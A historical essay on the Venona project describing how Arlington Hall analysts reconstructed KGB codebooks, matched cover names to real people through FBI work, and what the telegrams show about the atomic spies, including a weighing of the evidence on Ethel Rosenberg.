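Removing the key from a KGB telegram left four-digit code groups, and Arlington Hall had no codebook to look them up in. By the summer of 1946 its analysts had recovered about 2,000 code groups, half of them doubtful, and knew the meanings of only about 20.

### The first meanings

Codebreakers call this stage bookbreaking, and its main clues are each code group's frequency, position and context. For example, a telegram that answers an earlier one often cites it by number near the start, so the groups there probably include those for "your telegram" and some digits. According to the NSA's *POLYGLOT*, a short profile of Meredith Gardner, the earliest recoveries were numbers, dates, punctuation and common words such as prepositions.

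Gardner became the project's main bookbreaker, but he credited the first recovered code group meanings to Alice Joys and the next to Marie Meyer, a language scholar from the University of Chicago. In the classified NSA history, Benson and Phillips quote his note that the two women "found the code groups for months etc." Benson and Phillips could not find Joys on the Russian section's charts for 1946, and they think Burton Phillips may have supplied some of the early meanings. No one could tell what any telegram was about from the twenty or so known meanings.

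The bookbreakers tested a guess at a code group's meaning by checking that it fit wherever the group occurred and that the other message in the depth also made sense.

Katurah McDonald led the four to eight "readers" who did most of this fitting of code groups into pairs of messages. Ruby Johnson Sommers was one of the most productive, though she supposedly knew almost no Russian. Benson and Phillips attribute her success partly to speed and partly to either a remarkable memory or better Russian than she admitted.

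### Gardner and the spelling table

Gardner had taught German and Spanish at the University of Akron, and as a student had taken Russian lessons from a classmate's grandmother. He joined the Russian section in October 1945, worked on trade messages for a few months, then started work on the KGB codebook in the late spring or summer of 1946.

The first phrase he extracted, on 31 July, was in English. Part of a New York telegram seemed to be English words spelled in Russian letters, with gaps. From fragments that included NOT and WI, he guessed "Defense will not win wars". Thompson, a US Army historian, credits Meyer with helping him. Five days later Arlington Hall moved him to Bulgarian diplomatic messages, and he did not return to KGB messages until 4 November.

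In the next two weeks Gardner proposed meanings for 86 more groups, which brought the total to about 200 out of a possible 10,000. He called these meanings "assumed" because he still had to test them in other telegrams. Eventually, 82 of the 86 proved correct.

At that rate, rebuilding the codebook would have taken years, but Gardner then solved the section the KGB used for spelling. When a clerk needed a word that was not in the codebook, such as a foreign surname, he wrote a group meaning "spell", then groups for letters or short strings of letters, and finally a group meaning "end spell". The National Cryptologic Foundation's *1946* (2023) explains that Gardner recovered the spelling section by identifying those two markers.

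Spelled text is much easier to solve than ordinary coded text. A spelling table needs entries only for letters and common combinations, so the same few groups recur, and anyone who knows the language can fill in the missing letters of a half-solved word. Each new value helps with other spelled words, whereas the group for "battleship" helps only with telegrams that mention battleships.

The unit logged on 13 December that "Mr. Gardner has broken the digraphic code", apparently its term for the spelling table. Gardner's own account dates the main discoveries to the day before. He was working on a telegram of 2 May 1944 in which the New York residency sent Moscow the text of a note in English. Earl Browder, the American Communist leader, had written the note after talking to a party official. According to the note, if the election were held that day, Roosevelt would narrowly win the popular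 vote but lose the election because too many of his votes were in the South. The note was no use for catching spies, but it gave Gardner a long passage of spelled-out English.

On 20 December he broke into a telegram of 2 December 1944. He could read only the end, a list of seventeen scientists said to be "working on the problem", among them Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller. He could recover these names using the spelling table, even though he still knew few of the ordinary words in the codebook.

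The names had been transliterated into the Russian alphabet and back, which garbled some of them. "John Newman" is presumably John von Neumann, and "Werner Eisenberg" must be Werner Heisenberg, who was doing nuclear research for Germany. So the list shows what the KGB had been told about the bomb project, with at least one mistake. Gardner couldn't recover the part that named the person who supplied the list, so his translation begins with "[someone]". This was the third KGB telegram he had partly read, though some accounts call it the first, probably because of its subject.

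Another name took him a while to work out. A telegram of 27 November 1944 described Ethel Rosenberg, the wife of the agent LIBERAL. The clerk had spelled her first name with three groups instead of five, as E-THE-L, because the spelling table had a single group for the letters THE.

Gardner also made mistakes. In his first report on cover names, in the summer of 1947, he misread the last code group of LIBERAL's earlier cover name, ANTENNA, and gave it as ANTENKO. He was not yet sure of LIBERAL and listed it as "LIB??", with the full name as a possibility.

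### Stolen documents as cribs

During 1947 Gardner worked out more of the predictable groups, especially the punctuation, and began to use documents that the KGB had stolen. In the spring he partly read two New York telegrams of December 1944 that reproduced secret War Department reports, including the row and column headings and troop figures from one of them. Army intelligence found copies of the reports and gave them to him. He could then compare the code groups with the text they represented, using each report as a crib many lines long.

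Something similar happened with messages from Canberra to Moscow. In October 1947 Gardner and Philip Howse, a British codebreaker working at Arlington Hall, uncovered fragments of what looked like a British War Office publication. GCHQ traced the papers and sent them by early December. The messages dated from 1946, after the KGB had introduced another codebook, so the papers helped Gardner start on that codebook.

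Within a few years the bookbreakers had assigned more than 8,400 of the 10,000 values in the codebook that Gardner had first attacked. The work was slow. Benson and Phillips estimate that over nearly forty years the project may have spent as much as one person-year on each translation. They also suggest that 100 person-years of bookbreaking yielded up to 25,000 code groups. They convert this to one group every ten days, but their figures work out to about one group per person per working day.

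### The codebook from Petsamo

The Americans and British called Gardner's codebook Code 2A. The half-burned codebook that Finnish troops found at Petsamo in 1941 was a different one, Code 1B, which the KGB called *Pobjeda*, or "Victory".

| | Code 1B (Pobjeda) | Code 2A |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 1939 or earlier to late 1943 | Late 1943 to December 1945 |
| First solved by | Samuel Chew, 1953–54 | Meredith Gardner, from 1946 |
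| Help from a captured copy | Some, after the first break | None |

According to the NSA's public history, the older book stayed in use into 1944. The CIA's *Venona Part II Selected Messages 1939 1957*, a list of published translations, includes a San Francisco telegram of 31 October 1943 about the Pobjeda book, sent shortly before the KGB began to replace it.

The older book, 1B, was harder to solve because it was a two-part code. In a one-part code, the numbers follow the alphabetical order of the words, so if an analyst knows two groups, every group between them must stand for a word alphabetically between those two. In a two-part code, the numbers are assigned out of order. The clerk needs one list arranged by word for encoding and another arranged by number for decoding, and an analyst who knows one group learns nothing from it about its neighbours. Benson and Phillips call 1B "even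 tougher" because it had two parts, which implies that Code 2A was a one-part code, though they do not say so outright. Alphabetical order would help explain how the bookbreakers filled in so much of 2A from telegrams full of gaps.

Chew, who had exploited the regular lists in trade telegrams, made the first break into the older book by analysis alone. The NSA realised only then that it had owned a copy of part of the book since 1945.

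In the last days of the war in Europe, an Army team under Lieutenant Colonel Paul Neff had found a photocopy in a Saxon castle that held an archive of the German Foreign Office's codebreakers. The team got it out shortly before Soviet troops took over the area. Material from Petsamo also passed from the Finns to the Swedes in 1944, and reached the Americans and British in 1945 and 1946. This material included instructions for using the additive key and an emergency cipher system.

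The copy was of little use by itself, which helps explain a delay that looks careless. Codebreakers could not recognise it as the codebook used for the 1942 and 1943 telegrams until they had recovered code groups from those telegrams and worked out what some of them meant.

The photocopy is probably the source of a common belief that Venona began with a captured codebook. Spartacus Educational's *Venona Project* quotes Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, who wrote that Gardner started from the charred remains of a codebook found on a Finnish battlefield, which contained the groups for "Spell" and "Endspell". A charred codebook did exist and the spelling groups did matter, but Gardner found the groups by analysis, and they belonged to a different codebook. Another version is that the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime predecessor of the CIA, obtained Soviet codebooks that made the break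 possible. But according to the first volume of the NSA history, no KGB or GRU codebook from any source contributed to the decryptions made up to 1952.

The dates support this account, though an agency proud of its codebreakers might be expected to prefer it. The Finns took their codebook in June 1941, so it could not have given Gardner the values of one that the KGB introduced in late 1943. His errors also support the account, since he would not have written ANTENKO with the codebook in front of him.

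### Reading a published translation

The published translations have two kinds of gap. "Unrecovered" means that the codebreakers could in principle have obtained the Russian text but had too little material. "Unrecoverable" means that the Soviets had used the pad properly for that passage, so further work would not help. A long telegram took up several pad pages, and the text could become unreadable in mid-sentence when the clerk turned from a duplicated page to one that had not been duplicated.

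Question marks in the text show doubtful readings, such as "51(?) percent" in the election telegram. Some cover names were also doubtful, as Gardner warned in 1948 when he revised two telegrams that listed old and new ones. That year Colonel Harold Hayes, the head of Arlington Hall's parent agency, told the Navy that he could not "vouch for the absolute reliability" of translations based on only two messages in depth.

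The date on a translation can also be misleading. The analysts kept reworking telegrams as they learned more code groups, and the NSA released only the last and best version of each, so a translation dated 1952 may be of a telegram the FBI had seen in some form several years earlier. Even after the NSA decided in 1978 to close the project, its analysts issued thirty-nine first translations and reissued eight others.

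A revision could change who a telegram was about. Gardner's April 1948 translation of a New York telegram of 5 May 1944 described ANTENNA as a 25-year-old Communist who had studied at Cooper Union in New York, worked for the Army's Signal Corps and moved to Western Electric. Gardner did not yet have the telegram's first twenty-four groups. The version of 27 June 1950 included them and showed that ANTENNA was describing his friend Al Sarant. Benson and Phillips think the earlier version may have sent the FBI after the wrong man for a time.

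The footnotes to the translations are less reliable than the text. Analysts who identified a cover name rarely went back to correct older translations, so some notes still list MER and ALBERT as unidentified, while others correctly identify both as Iskhak Akhmerov. A note on a telegram of October 1944 identified BUMBLE-BEE as David Greenglass, Ethel Rosenberg's brother, who spied on the atomic bomb project. Somebody later crossed this out by hand and wrote in the name of the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann, which the NSA's public history confirms is correct for that telegram. The KGB also occasionally gave the same cover name to more than one person, so a correct identification in one telegram does not always apply to another.

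Relying on a single translation for an identification is therefore unwise. The Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014) is convenient for checking old footnotes. It lists cover names in capitals, as the translations do, with the real name where it is known and a note where it is not.

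## Matching cover names to people

In June 1947 Gardner wrote a short memorandum listing 22 cover names from the telegrams, but he could not identify any of the people behind them. A telegram might reveal where an agent worked or that he was married, but somebody then had to find the person who fit those facts.

### Gardner's reports and the FBI's files

Between July 1947 and August 1948 Gardner wrote eleven special reports on cover names. The first, sixteen pages long, probably contained every cover name he had found by then. Where he could, he noted what the telegrams revealed about the person behind each name. The NSA's classified history quotes his entry for the man he then called "LIB??". The entry gives an earlier cover name, lists six appearances between 22 October and 20 December 1944, and mentions a wife called Ethel, aged 29 and married for perhaps five years. An investigator could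 check most of this against a real person.

Gardner also looked for a pattern in the cover names. He sorted about 75 of them into families, such as Russian first names, mythological figures and animals, but found no system that would help identify anyone. He did identify KOMAR ("gnat") as Viktor Kravchenko, a Soviet purchasing official who had defected in 1944.

Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence tried another shortcut by asking Wesley Reynolds, the FBI's liaison officer, for every Soviet cover name in the FBI's files. Reynolds expected to find a handful but got about 200, which he delivered in early September 1947. Benson and Phillips don't believe that any of them belonged to the people in Gardner's reports. Some of the people on the list had never operated in the United States. Agents also commonly used one name at meetings while the KGB used another in its telegrams. Elizabeth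 Bentley was UMNITSA, or "good girl", in the telegrams, but the agents she met knew her as Helen.

The list did at least start the FBI and Arlington Hall working together. From October 1948 Robert Lamphere of the FBI was in regular contact with Gardner, and the method they used had five steps:

1. Collect every telegram that mentioned the cover name.
2. List the facts about its bearer.
3. Search the files for people who fit.
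4. Investigate the likeliest candidate.
5. Test the candidate against other telegrams as they became readable.

Arlington Hall kept a cover-name book, which NSA's *VENONA Historical Monograph #6* dates to early 1949. Under each cover name, analysts listed the date and number of every message in which it appeared, along with any other cover names for the same person. They added the true name in pen or pencil if they learned it.

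The FBI's information could also help the codebreakers. In August 1948 Frank Rowlett asked for Bentley's grand jury testimony because anything known about the KGB from other sources might help recover more text. A fuller text could then reveal more about the people in it. In a passage that Hatch quotes, Lamphere later compared the decrypts to keys for a KGB building whose layout he did not know.

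According to the NSA's public history, the FBI made most of the American identifications by searching its files and investigating intensively. The British made some, and the CIA contributed others from 1953.

### Clues that led to a name

KGB telegrams sometimes gave a person's real name alongside the cover name. On 23 August 1944 the New York residency asked Moscow to approve the recruitment of Vitalij Mamlyga, "henceforth EM", a Soviet citizen who worked as a ship-loading inspector. His job for the KGB was to watch the people loading ships in the port. He had left the country long before Gardner read the telegram, so the identification was of no use to the FBI.

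An officer proposing a recruit had to tell Moscow who the person was, but could use the cover name alone after that. If the codebreakers could read the telegram that introduced a cover name, they knew who it referred to in all the others. Benson and Phillips think that some important agents could not have been identified any other way. Theodore Hall, one of the atomic spies, was identified from a telegram that gave his real name.

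The formula could also identify someone indirectly. A telegram of January 1945 introduces "ZORA's stepfather (henceforth KIN)". ZORA was Flora Wovschin, who worked for several government agencies during the war. KIN was therefore her stepfather, Enos Wicher.

A stolen document was another kind of clue, because only certain people could have obtained it. In December 1944 the New York residency sent two telegrams that each reproduced a War Department report, and it named the source of each report. ROBERT had supplied one on the planned size of the post-war Army, and PILOT had supplied one on where Army troops were deployed. In November 1948 the FBI told Arlington Hall that ROBERT was Gregory Silvermaster, a government official, and that PILOT was Ludwig Ullman, who lived with Silvermaster and his wife Helen, called DORA in the telegrams.

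The documents alone probably did not lead the FBI to Silvermaster. He ran a group of agents, so a report he passed to the KGB could have originated with one of them. But Bentley had described the group to the FBI in November 1945, which gave investigators a set of people to compare with the cover names.

Identifying HOMER took longer. In September 1947 Gardner reported that a source called GOMER, the Russian spelling of Homer, had supplied information about Roosevelt and Churchill's meetings in Quebec in 1944. Further work showed that the source, sometimes called just "G", had passed on important British documents in Washington. According to Spartacus Educational's *Meredith Gardner*, the codebreakers asked for copies of the British embassy's telegrams and compared them with the KGB's. An August 1944 telegram in Benson and Phillips's second volume helps explain why this was worth doing. In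 it the New York residency, apparently answering a complaint from Moscow, insisted that it had sent HOMER's information in condensed form but "word for word".

That comparison could point to the embassy, but many people there handled telegrams. The decisive clue came in the spring of 1951, when the codebreakers recovered part of a June 1944 telegram and learned that HOMER's wife was living in New York with her mother while she waited to have a baby. This fitted Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the embassy, and few of his colleagues could have matched all of it. His American wife was pregnant and staying in New York that summer, and he travelled from Washington to see her.

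According to another NSA monograph, a small set of London messages, mostly from September 1945, also helped to identify Maclean and two other British KGB agents, Kim Philby and Guy Burgess. Gardner wrote a short account of the HOMER case from Arlington Hall's side, but the NSA warns against treating it as a full chronology of the investigation.

The telegrams about SIMA gave details of her employment. In July 1944 she was working in the Justice Department's economic warfare section. On 31 December the residency reported that she had found a job in the branch that registered foreign agents. A week later it expected her to start around 15 February and move to Washington. Judith Coplon had joined the Justice Department in New York after graduating from Barnard College in 1943, and transferred to Washington in early 1945. Few employees can have made the same move at the same time. The FBI told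 Arlington Hall in early 1949 that SIMA was Coplon.

In a telegram of March 1945, Moscow referred to SIMA's chief as "Woolworth". Investigators concluded that this was probably a mistake for Robert Wohlforth, who ran the economic warfare section. The match is further evidence that SIMA worked in that section, but it does not by itself single out Coplon from her colleagues.

Coplon's cover name, SIMA, appears in seventeen telegrams, and the NSA could read fourteen of them well enough to translate. The FBI may have had fewer details in 1949 than the published versions contain. It also needed evidence that Coplon was still spying, which it obtained by arresting her at a meeting with a KGB officer while she was carrying classified information.

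### Wrong matches

The first attempt to identify people from Gardner's reports came on 1 August 1947, ten days after the first report, when Colonel Lester Forney of Army intelligence suggested identities for six of the cover names. All six were wrong. Forney also advised keeping an eye on Silvermaster, who he thought might be SERGEJ. He was right to suspect Silvermaster, but Silvermaster's cover name was ROBERT, the next one in Forney's note. SERGEJ was Vladimir Pravdin, a KGB officer who worked under cover at TASS and later met Coplon. The mistake could have put facts about Pravdin in Silvermaster's file.

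The FBI's first tentative identification of LIBERAL, in May 1948, was also wrong, although the person it chose had links to Soviet espionage. A month earlier, Gardner had circulated a report containing the telegram whose description of Alfred Sarant he mistook for one of ANTENNA. He also wrote in the report that so much was now known about LIBERAL that "it would seem possible to identify him".

According to one telegram, its subject had taken a course at Cooper Union. This detail ruled out the right man, Julius Rosenberg, who had studied at City College. An investigator who gave it as much weight as the telegram about LIBERAL's wife Ethel would have been looking for someone who did not exist. Gardner and Oliver Kirby, who ran the Russian section, later recalled that Army intelligence had correctly named Rosenberg before the FBI did. Lamphere did not believe this, and the FBI still listed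 LIBERAL as unidentified on 23 June 1950.

A gap in the text could also mislead. In a memorandum of June 1947, Gardner noted that the cover name NIK appeared in the same telegram as the true names of several wealthy Americans. By 1951 he had recovered more of the text and found that the telegram contained several separate messages, and that the one mentioning NIK had nothing to do with the Americans.

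Gardner faced a similar problem with ENORMOZ. One telegram mentioned a man connected with ENORMOZ and then, after ten unreadable code groups, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. Gardner admitted that the subject might have changed in the gap but doubted that it had. This time he was right, and ENORMOZ was the cover name for the atomic bomb project.

The KGB reused some cover names, as it did with BUMBLE-BEE, and also gave some people a second one, which split the facts about them between two names. Bentley appears seven times as UMNITSA and seven times as MIRNA. Bernard Schuster, the KGB's contact in the American Communist Party, was ECHO on 6 October 1944 and DICK three weeks later. Telegrams that listed old and new names together were therefore especially valuable.

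### How many people

Howard Vincent of GCHQ counted the cover names in the traffic. For the American stations, his figures are:

| Traffic | Identified | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, New York | 221 | 322 |
| KGB, San Francisco | 67 | 75 |
| KGB, Washington | 7 | 8 |
| GRU and Naval GRU, New York | 17 | 31 |
| GRU and Naval GRU, Washington | 17 | 53 |

The analysts identified 329 of the 818 cover names, or about 40 per cent. The count leaves out places and organisations but includes Soviet intelligence officers and public figures, so many of the names did not belong to American spies. Benson made several counts of his own, could not reconcile them, and used Vincent's.

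Benson estimated that there were about 245 American agents. He could name about 145 of them, of whom about 122 had identified cover names and another 23 or so appear only under their real names. He guessed that the unidentified cover names accounted for the other 100. Most of those names appear three times or fewer, and he thought a significant minority of them belonged to Russians.

The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, in their book *Venona* (1999), arrived at a higher total:

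| | Identified | Not identified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson and Phillips | about 145 | about 100 | about 245 |
| Haynes and Klehr | 171 | 178 | 349 |

The totals differ partly because they use different definitions. Benson tried to count Americans secretly in the service of the KGB or GRU, and was not always sure who counted as American. Haynes and Klehr counted citizens, immigrants and permanent residents who had a "covert relationship" with Soviet intelligence. But 78 of the 104 extra people come from the unidentified group, where Benson used a round number and Haynes and Klehr listed individual cover names. The two sources' counts of named people are much closer, so those figures deserve more confidence than either total.

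Neither total covers every Soviet agent in America. The codebreakers read no KGB traffic from Los Angeles, and much less GRU traffic than KGB traffic overall. Benson would have expected to find Steve Nelson, a Communist organiser who worked for the KGB, in the Los Angeles telegrams.

### What a name in a telegram proves

Critics object that lists like Haynes and Klehr's label people as spies because of how they were mentioned. Victor Navasky, the publisher of *The Nation*, complained in 2001 that their list of 349 people gave readers the unproven impression that everyone on it had taken part in espionage. A KGB officer could write about someone without that person's knowledge, and a source might think he was just talking to a Soviet journalist.

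The NSA had given a similar warning in a notice at the front of its own classified history. The agency wrote that a name in the traffic is "not to be taken as certain proof" of secret or illegal involvement with the Soviet services. It noted that some people might have been helping the FBI or an allied service, and it ruled out using the study as a basis for legal or administrative action.

Besides public figures such as Roosevelt and Churchill, the telegrams mention other innocent people. Kravchenko had a cover name because the KGB was hunting him. Benson and Phillips are certain that Aleksej Stupenkov was not a Soviet agent either, though he looks more suspicious. He was a Russian-born Marine sergeant who sometimes guarded the Navy's codebreaking centre, and both the KGB and the Naval GRU took an interest in him. The KGB, which described him as a fascist, hoped to use his access to Kravchenko.

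Other cases are harder to judge. Sometimes the KGB discussed recruiting a person, but no readable telegram shows whether it went ahead. Some of its officers met well-informed Americans as part of their cover jobs, and a telegram may not show whether a meeting was secret. Even so, Benson finds most cases fairly clear. If the residency described someone as a devoted Communist who wanted to help and came recommended by other agents, he does not think a historian needs to see Moscow's approval.

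The evidence about SIMA depends heavily on which telegrams are readable. Coplon already had that cover name in July 1944, when the residency was still asking permission to recruit her. If that were the only readable telegram, it would prove that the KGB was interested in her but not that she knew it. In a telegram of 8 January 1945, after Pravdin had met her, the residency reported that she knew which country she was working for and was pleased about it. Officers had an incentive to make their recruits sound keen, so this report is not conclusive, but her arrest with classified information four years later supports it.

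Bentley is the main supporting witness for many others. Twenty-nine Americans whom she linked to the KGB appear in the telegrams, and Benson and Phillips take this to confirm that she told the truth. Their argument is partly circular, because they also say that her information helped identify the cover names. The telegrams corroborate her more strongly where they give a person's real name, or a detail that she had not supplied and that investigators could check elsewhere.

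## What the messages showed about the atomic bomb spies

In July 1995, the NSA released its first Venona translations, 49 telegrams that it linked to espionage against the atomic bomb project. Benson and Phillips think the identification of Klaus Fuchs, the Rosenbergs and their agents was probably Venona's greatest contribution to American counterintelligence.

### Kvasnikov's section

NSA's *Introductory History of VENONA and Guide to the Translations*, which accompanied the release, lists 47 telegrams from the KGB, one from the GRU and one from Soviet diplomats. In the GRU telegram, sent in August 1943, the New York station reported large-scale experiments at "Radiation Laboratories" in Sacramento and suggested a way to approach a professor there. The Radiation Laboratory was actually in Berkeley. The codebreakers read so little GRU traffic that this one telegram doesn't indicate how much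 intelligence the GRU collected.

Leonid Kvasnikov, who appears in the messages as ANTON, ran the KGB's atomic espionage from New York. He headed the residency's scientific and technical section, whose agents also supplied material on jet aircraft, radar and rockets. Moscow had told the section to work as a partly or even wholly independent residency, so Kvasnikov, rather than the resident, signed some of its telegrams. He later told Italian television that he had been in charge of the KGB's atomic espionage in the United States.

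Most of his sources changed cover names in the autumn of 1944:

| Person | Earlier cover name | Later cover name |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | REST | CHARLES |
| Harry Gold, courier | GUS ("goose") | ARNO |
| Julius Rosenberg | ANTENNA | LIBERAL |
| David Greenglass | ShMEL ("bumblebee") | KALIBR |
| Unidentified | FOGEL | PERS |

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs, whose cover name was REST, was a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb for Britain. On 9 February 1944 Kvasnikov reported that Gold had met REST for the first time four days earlier. REST belonged to the British mission working on ENORMOZ, and he described American work on separating isotopes, which extracts the uranium suitable for a bomb from the far more common kind. One method used electromagnets, and the other, gaseous diffusion, forced a gas through membranes.

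In June the residency reported receiving the third part of a paper numbered MSN-12 from Fuchs, whose cover name was REST. He had also told Gold that the British and Americans had quarrelled over diffusion research and that he might have to leave within six weeks. The residency asked Moscow for 500 dollars to reward him but could not hand it over, because he missed a meeting on 5 August. Gold went to his apartment and heard that he had left for Britain. In fact Fuchs had moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory designing the bomb, so the KGB had temporarily lost track of one of its best sources just as he became more valuable.

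These telegrams contained unusually good clues for investigators. In August 1949 Philip Howse, the British codebreaker at Arlington Hall, told GCHQ that a group of them concerned atomic research and that at least one of the spies seemed to be British. The residency had garbled the title of MSN-12, but investigators could trace the paper by its number, and Fuchs was its author. Authorship alone did not prove that he had passed it on, but Gold had also visited REST's sister in America, and Fuchs had a sister there, Kristel Heineman.

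The NSA's public history dates the identification of Fuchs to the summer of 1949. British investigators questioned him late that year, and he had confessed by the end of January 1950. Gold also confessed, so both participants confirmed that the meetings described in the telegrams had taken place.

### Theodore Hall

The residency used Hall's real name when it first reported on him, so identifying him took no such detective work. On 12 November 1944 it told Moscow that Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old Harvard graduate and the son of a furrier, had given a report on Los Alamos to Sergej Kurnakov, a KGB officer who wrote military commentary for a newspaper. Hall had come forward on the advice of his friend Saville Sax.

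Anatolij Yakovlev, one of Kvasnikov's officers, had to decide quickly because Hall was due back at Los Alamos in two days. Yakovlev and the resident let Kurnakov sound Hall out and arrange to keep in touch with him through Sax. The usual background check came afterwards, and in late January 1945 the residency was still waiting for the result. Kurnakov was then the only officer who had met Hall.

By then Hall's cover name was MLAD ("young") and Sax's was STAR ("old"). On 26 May 1945 the residency sent Moscow MLAD's list of places working on the bomb. It included Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, and a site near Carlsbad, New Mexico, for "practical testing". The first test took place in New Mexico seven weeks later. Robert Lamphere of the FBI concluded that the list was Hall's own digest because it did not read like quotations from official documents.

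On 5 July Moscow complained that an incident involving another young physicist had compromised MLAD. It blamed Yakovlev and ordered the residency to telegraph a report on every meeting with an atomic source. These reports would have given Arlington Hall a fuller record of the operation if the pads had still had duplicated pages.

The government never tried Hall, so no court tested the identification. But the telegram with his name, age and education leaves little doubt about it, and in 1997 he gave journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel a statement for their book *Bombshell* that came close to a confession.

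### David Greenglass

Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, was Ethel Rosenberg's younger brother. The KGB reached him through his wife, Ruth. On 21 September 1944 the residency reported that LIBERAL had recommended her, with the idea of using her home as a safe flat where agents could meet. It gave her real name and added that her husband was working at the ENORMOZ plant near Santa Fe.

In November Ruth, now code-named OSA ("wasp"), agreed to help recruit her husband, KALIBR, and set off to visit him. On 16 December the residency reported that he was ready to help and had already been thinking about it. He came to New York on leave in January and supplied a hand-drawn plan of Los Alamos and what he knew about the work and staff there.

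He knew much less than Fuchs or Hall. The residency understood from him that the laboratory's basic task was to make a mechanism to serve as the detonator. A machinist making parts for the explosive assembly might well describe the whole project that way.

Greenglass confessed in 1950, after Fuchs's confession had led the FBI to Gold. Gold had visited both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip to New Mexico in June 1945, so he could lead investigators from one to the other. The residency had warned Moscow in December 1944 that concentrating all the atomic contacts on Gold (ARNO) was risky.

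### Julius Rosenberg and his engineers

The NSA translated 21 of the 23 telegrams in which Rosenberg's cover names appear. The other two yielded little except cover names. Most of the 21 concern the management of a group of engineers who were stealing military technology, not the bomb.

Rosenberg found the recruits. In May 1944 the residency asked permission to recruit Alfred Sarant, whom Rosenberg had recommended. In July Rosenberg visited Max Elitcher, an old schoolfriend in Washington who worked on naval gun control, and recommended him too. William Perl, an aeronautical engineer, supplied material that the residency thought deserved 500 dollars. A source called HUGHES delivered seventeen drawings of a new airborne radar. Benson and Phillips think that HUGHES and another source, METR, were Sarant and Joel Barr, but could not tell which was which.

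The volume of documents caused trouble. The residency had been photographing them at the consulate, but in May it told Moscow that American surveillance made carrying them there dangerous, so it wanted the agents to do the photographing themselves. It could not buy suitable cameras in New York and asked Moscow to get them through Mexico, at 200 dollars each. In December Kvasnikov reported that LIBERAL was looking after eight people as well as doing the filming, and feared he would collapse from overwork. Moscow awarded LIBERAL a bonus of 1,000 dollars the following March.

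Rosenberg's part in atomic espionage was to bring in the Greenglasses. According to one telegram, when David was due in New York, Rosenberg pleaded "ignorance of the problem" and asked for a Soviet officer to question David instead. Rosenberg's sons, Michael and Robert Meeropol, who took their adoptive parents' surname, cite the telegram against the charge that he stole atomic secrets. In *Declassified US Memo on Ethel Rosenberg Confirms She Was No Spy*, they accept that he spied on military industry. The telegram is good evidence that he could not judge atomic material himself, but it also shows him arranging for somebody else to obtain it, as a recruiter and organiser would.

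The identification of LIBERAL as Julius Rosenberg is secure because LIBERAL had a wife named Ethel and his in-laws were recruited. Greenglass's confession and Barr's later flight to the Soviet Union also support it. Benson and Phillips call the evidence against Julius in the telegrams "overwhelming", but they do not say this of the evidence against Ethel.

### Ethel Rosenberg

Ethel's conduct appears in only two of the telegrams. On 21 September 1944, the residency reported that "LIBERAL and his wife" recommended Ruth Greenglass as intelligent and clever. On 27 November, it answered Moscow's request for information about Ethel, describing her as 29 years old, married for five years, a Communist since 1938 and a devoted person. It said she knew about her husband's work and the roles of METR and another source, NIL. The telegram continues: "In view of delicate health does not work."

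The dispute is about whether the last phrase means that Ethel had no job or that she did no work for the KGB. The residency used "work" in both senses. It asked to bring one recruit "into our work", and it noted that Elitcher's wife "works at the War Department". The sentence before the disputed one favours the second meaning, because "her husband's work" there must be espionage. But the telegram is a short biography, so one would expect it to mention employment, and Ethel had no job outside the home.

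According to the NSA's classified history, Meredith Gardner himself suggested in his special report of 12 August 1948 that the KGB might be using the word "work" to mean conspiratorial work. On 22 August 1950, eleven days after the FBI arrested Ethel Rosenberg, he wrote a memorandum summarising what was known of the atomic spy ring. Gardner wrote that, according to the November telegram, she knew about her husband's work but because of ill health "did not engage in the work herself". The NSA released the memorandum in August 2024 in response to a request from her sons. The *Exonerate Ethel Rosenberg Press Kit* (2024), which their campaign issued, includes a transcript of the relevant part.

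Her sons believe this settles the matter. They argue that Gardner was only speculating in 1948 but was sure by 1950, and had therefore concluded that their mother was not a spy. They add that the KGB gave its agents cover names and never gave her one.

Klehr and Kramer (2024), in *Despite Fresh Evidence Ethel Rosenberg Is Still Guilty*, reply that the memorandum confirms she was involved in a spy ring. They consider the death sentence excessive but the conviction justified. The Meeropols quote a passage from the opposing commentary that describes Gardner's wording as "an imprecise paraphrase" of the telegram. ABC News' *Declassified memo from US codebreaker sheds light on Ethel Rosenberg's Cold War* quotes Klehr as saying that she may not have passed on secrets, but that he believes she took an active part in her husband's network.

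The memorandum is weaker evidence than her sons claim. Gardner was summarising the November telegram, so his sentence shows how he read it and adds no new fact about her. He also summarised loosely in at least one other place, where he calls Greenglass an "atomic scientist". Still, few people knew the KGB's vocabulary as well as Gardner did, so his choice of the second meaning deserves some weight.

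If he was right, the KGB reported that she took no part in the work, which is hard to reconcile with the trial judge's description of her as a "full-fledged partner". If the phrase referred to employment, the telegram does not show whether she helped. Neither reading clears her of knowing about the espionage or of recommending Ruth. The charge was conspiracy, so the prosecution did not have to prove that she had handled secrets.

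Ethel Rosenberg's lack of a cover name is also some evidence that the residency regarded her as a trusted wife and not as an agent. It is weaker evidence than her sons claim, because some apparent agents appear only under their real names. But the residency gave Ruth Greenglass a cover name within weeks of proposing her recruitment, and Ethel still had none when it described her to Moscow.

Benson and Phillips thought that the best evidence against Ethel was the testimony at her trial, but that testimony has since lost most of its value. Her brother told the court that she had typed up his notes for the Soviets. In 2001 he admitted on television that he had lied about her to protect his wife, Ruth. In grand jury testimony unsealed in 2015, he had sworn that he never spoke to his sister about the espionage. Even the Wall Street Journal commentary *Grasping at Straws to Try to Exonerate Ethel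 Rosenberg* accepts that nothing he told the grand jury implicated her. Ruth had told the grand jury that she wrote out the notes herself. The telegrams still provide evidence that Ethel knew of the espionage and supported it, and that she had some part in recruiting Ruth.

### PERS, QUANTUM and VEKSEL

The NSA's 1995 guide ranked PERS, an unidentified source, as equal in importance to Hall. Little of what he supplied is readable. In February 1944, under his earlier cover name FOGEL, he gave the residency a report on ENORMOZ, but more than 450 code groups are missing from the telegram reporting this. In June he provided two secret plans showing the layout of an ENORMOZ plant.

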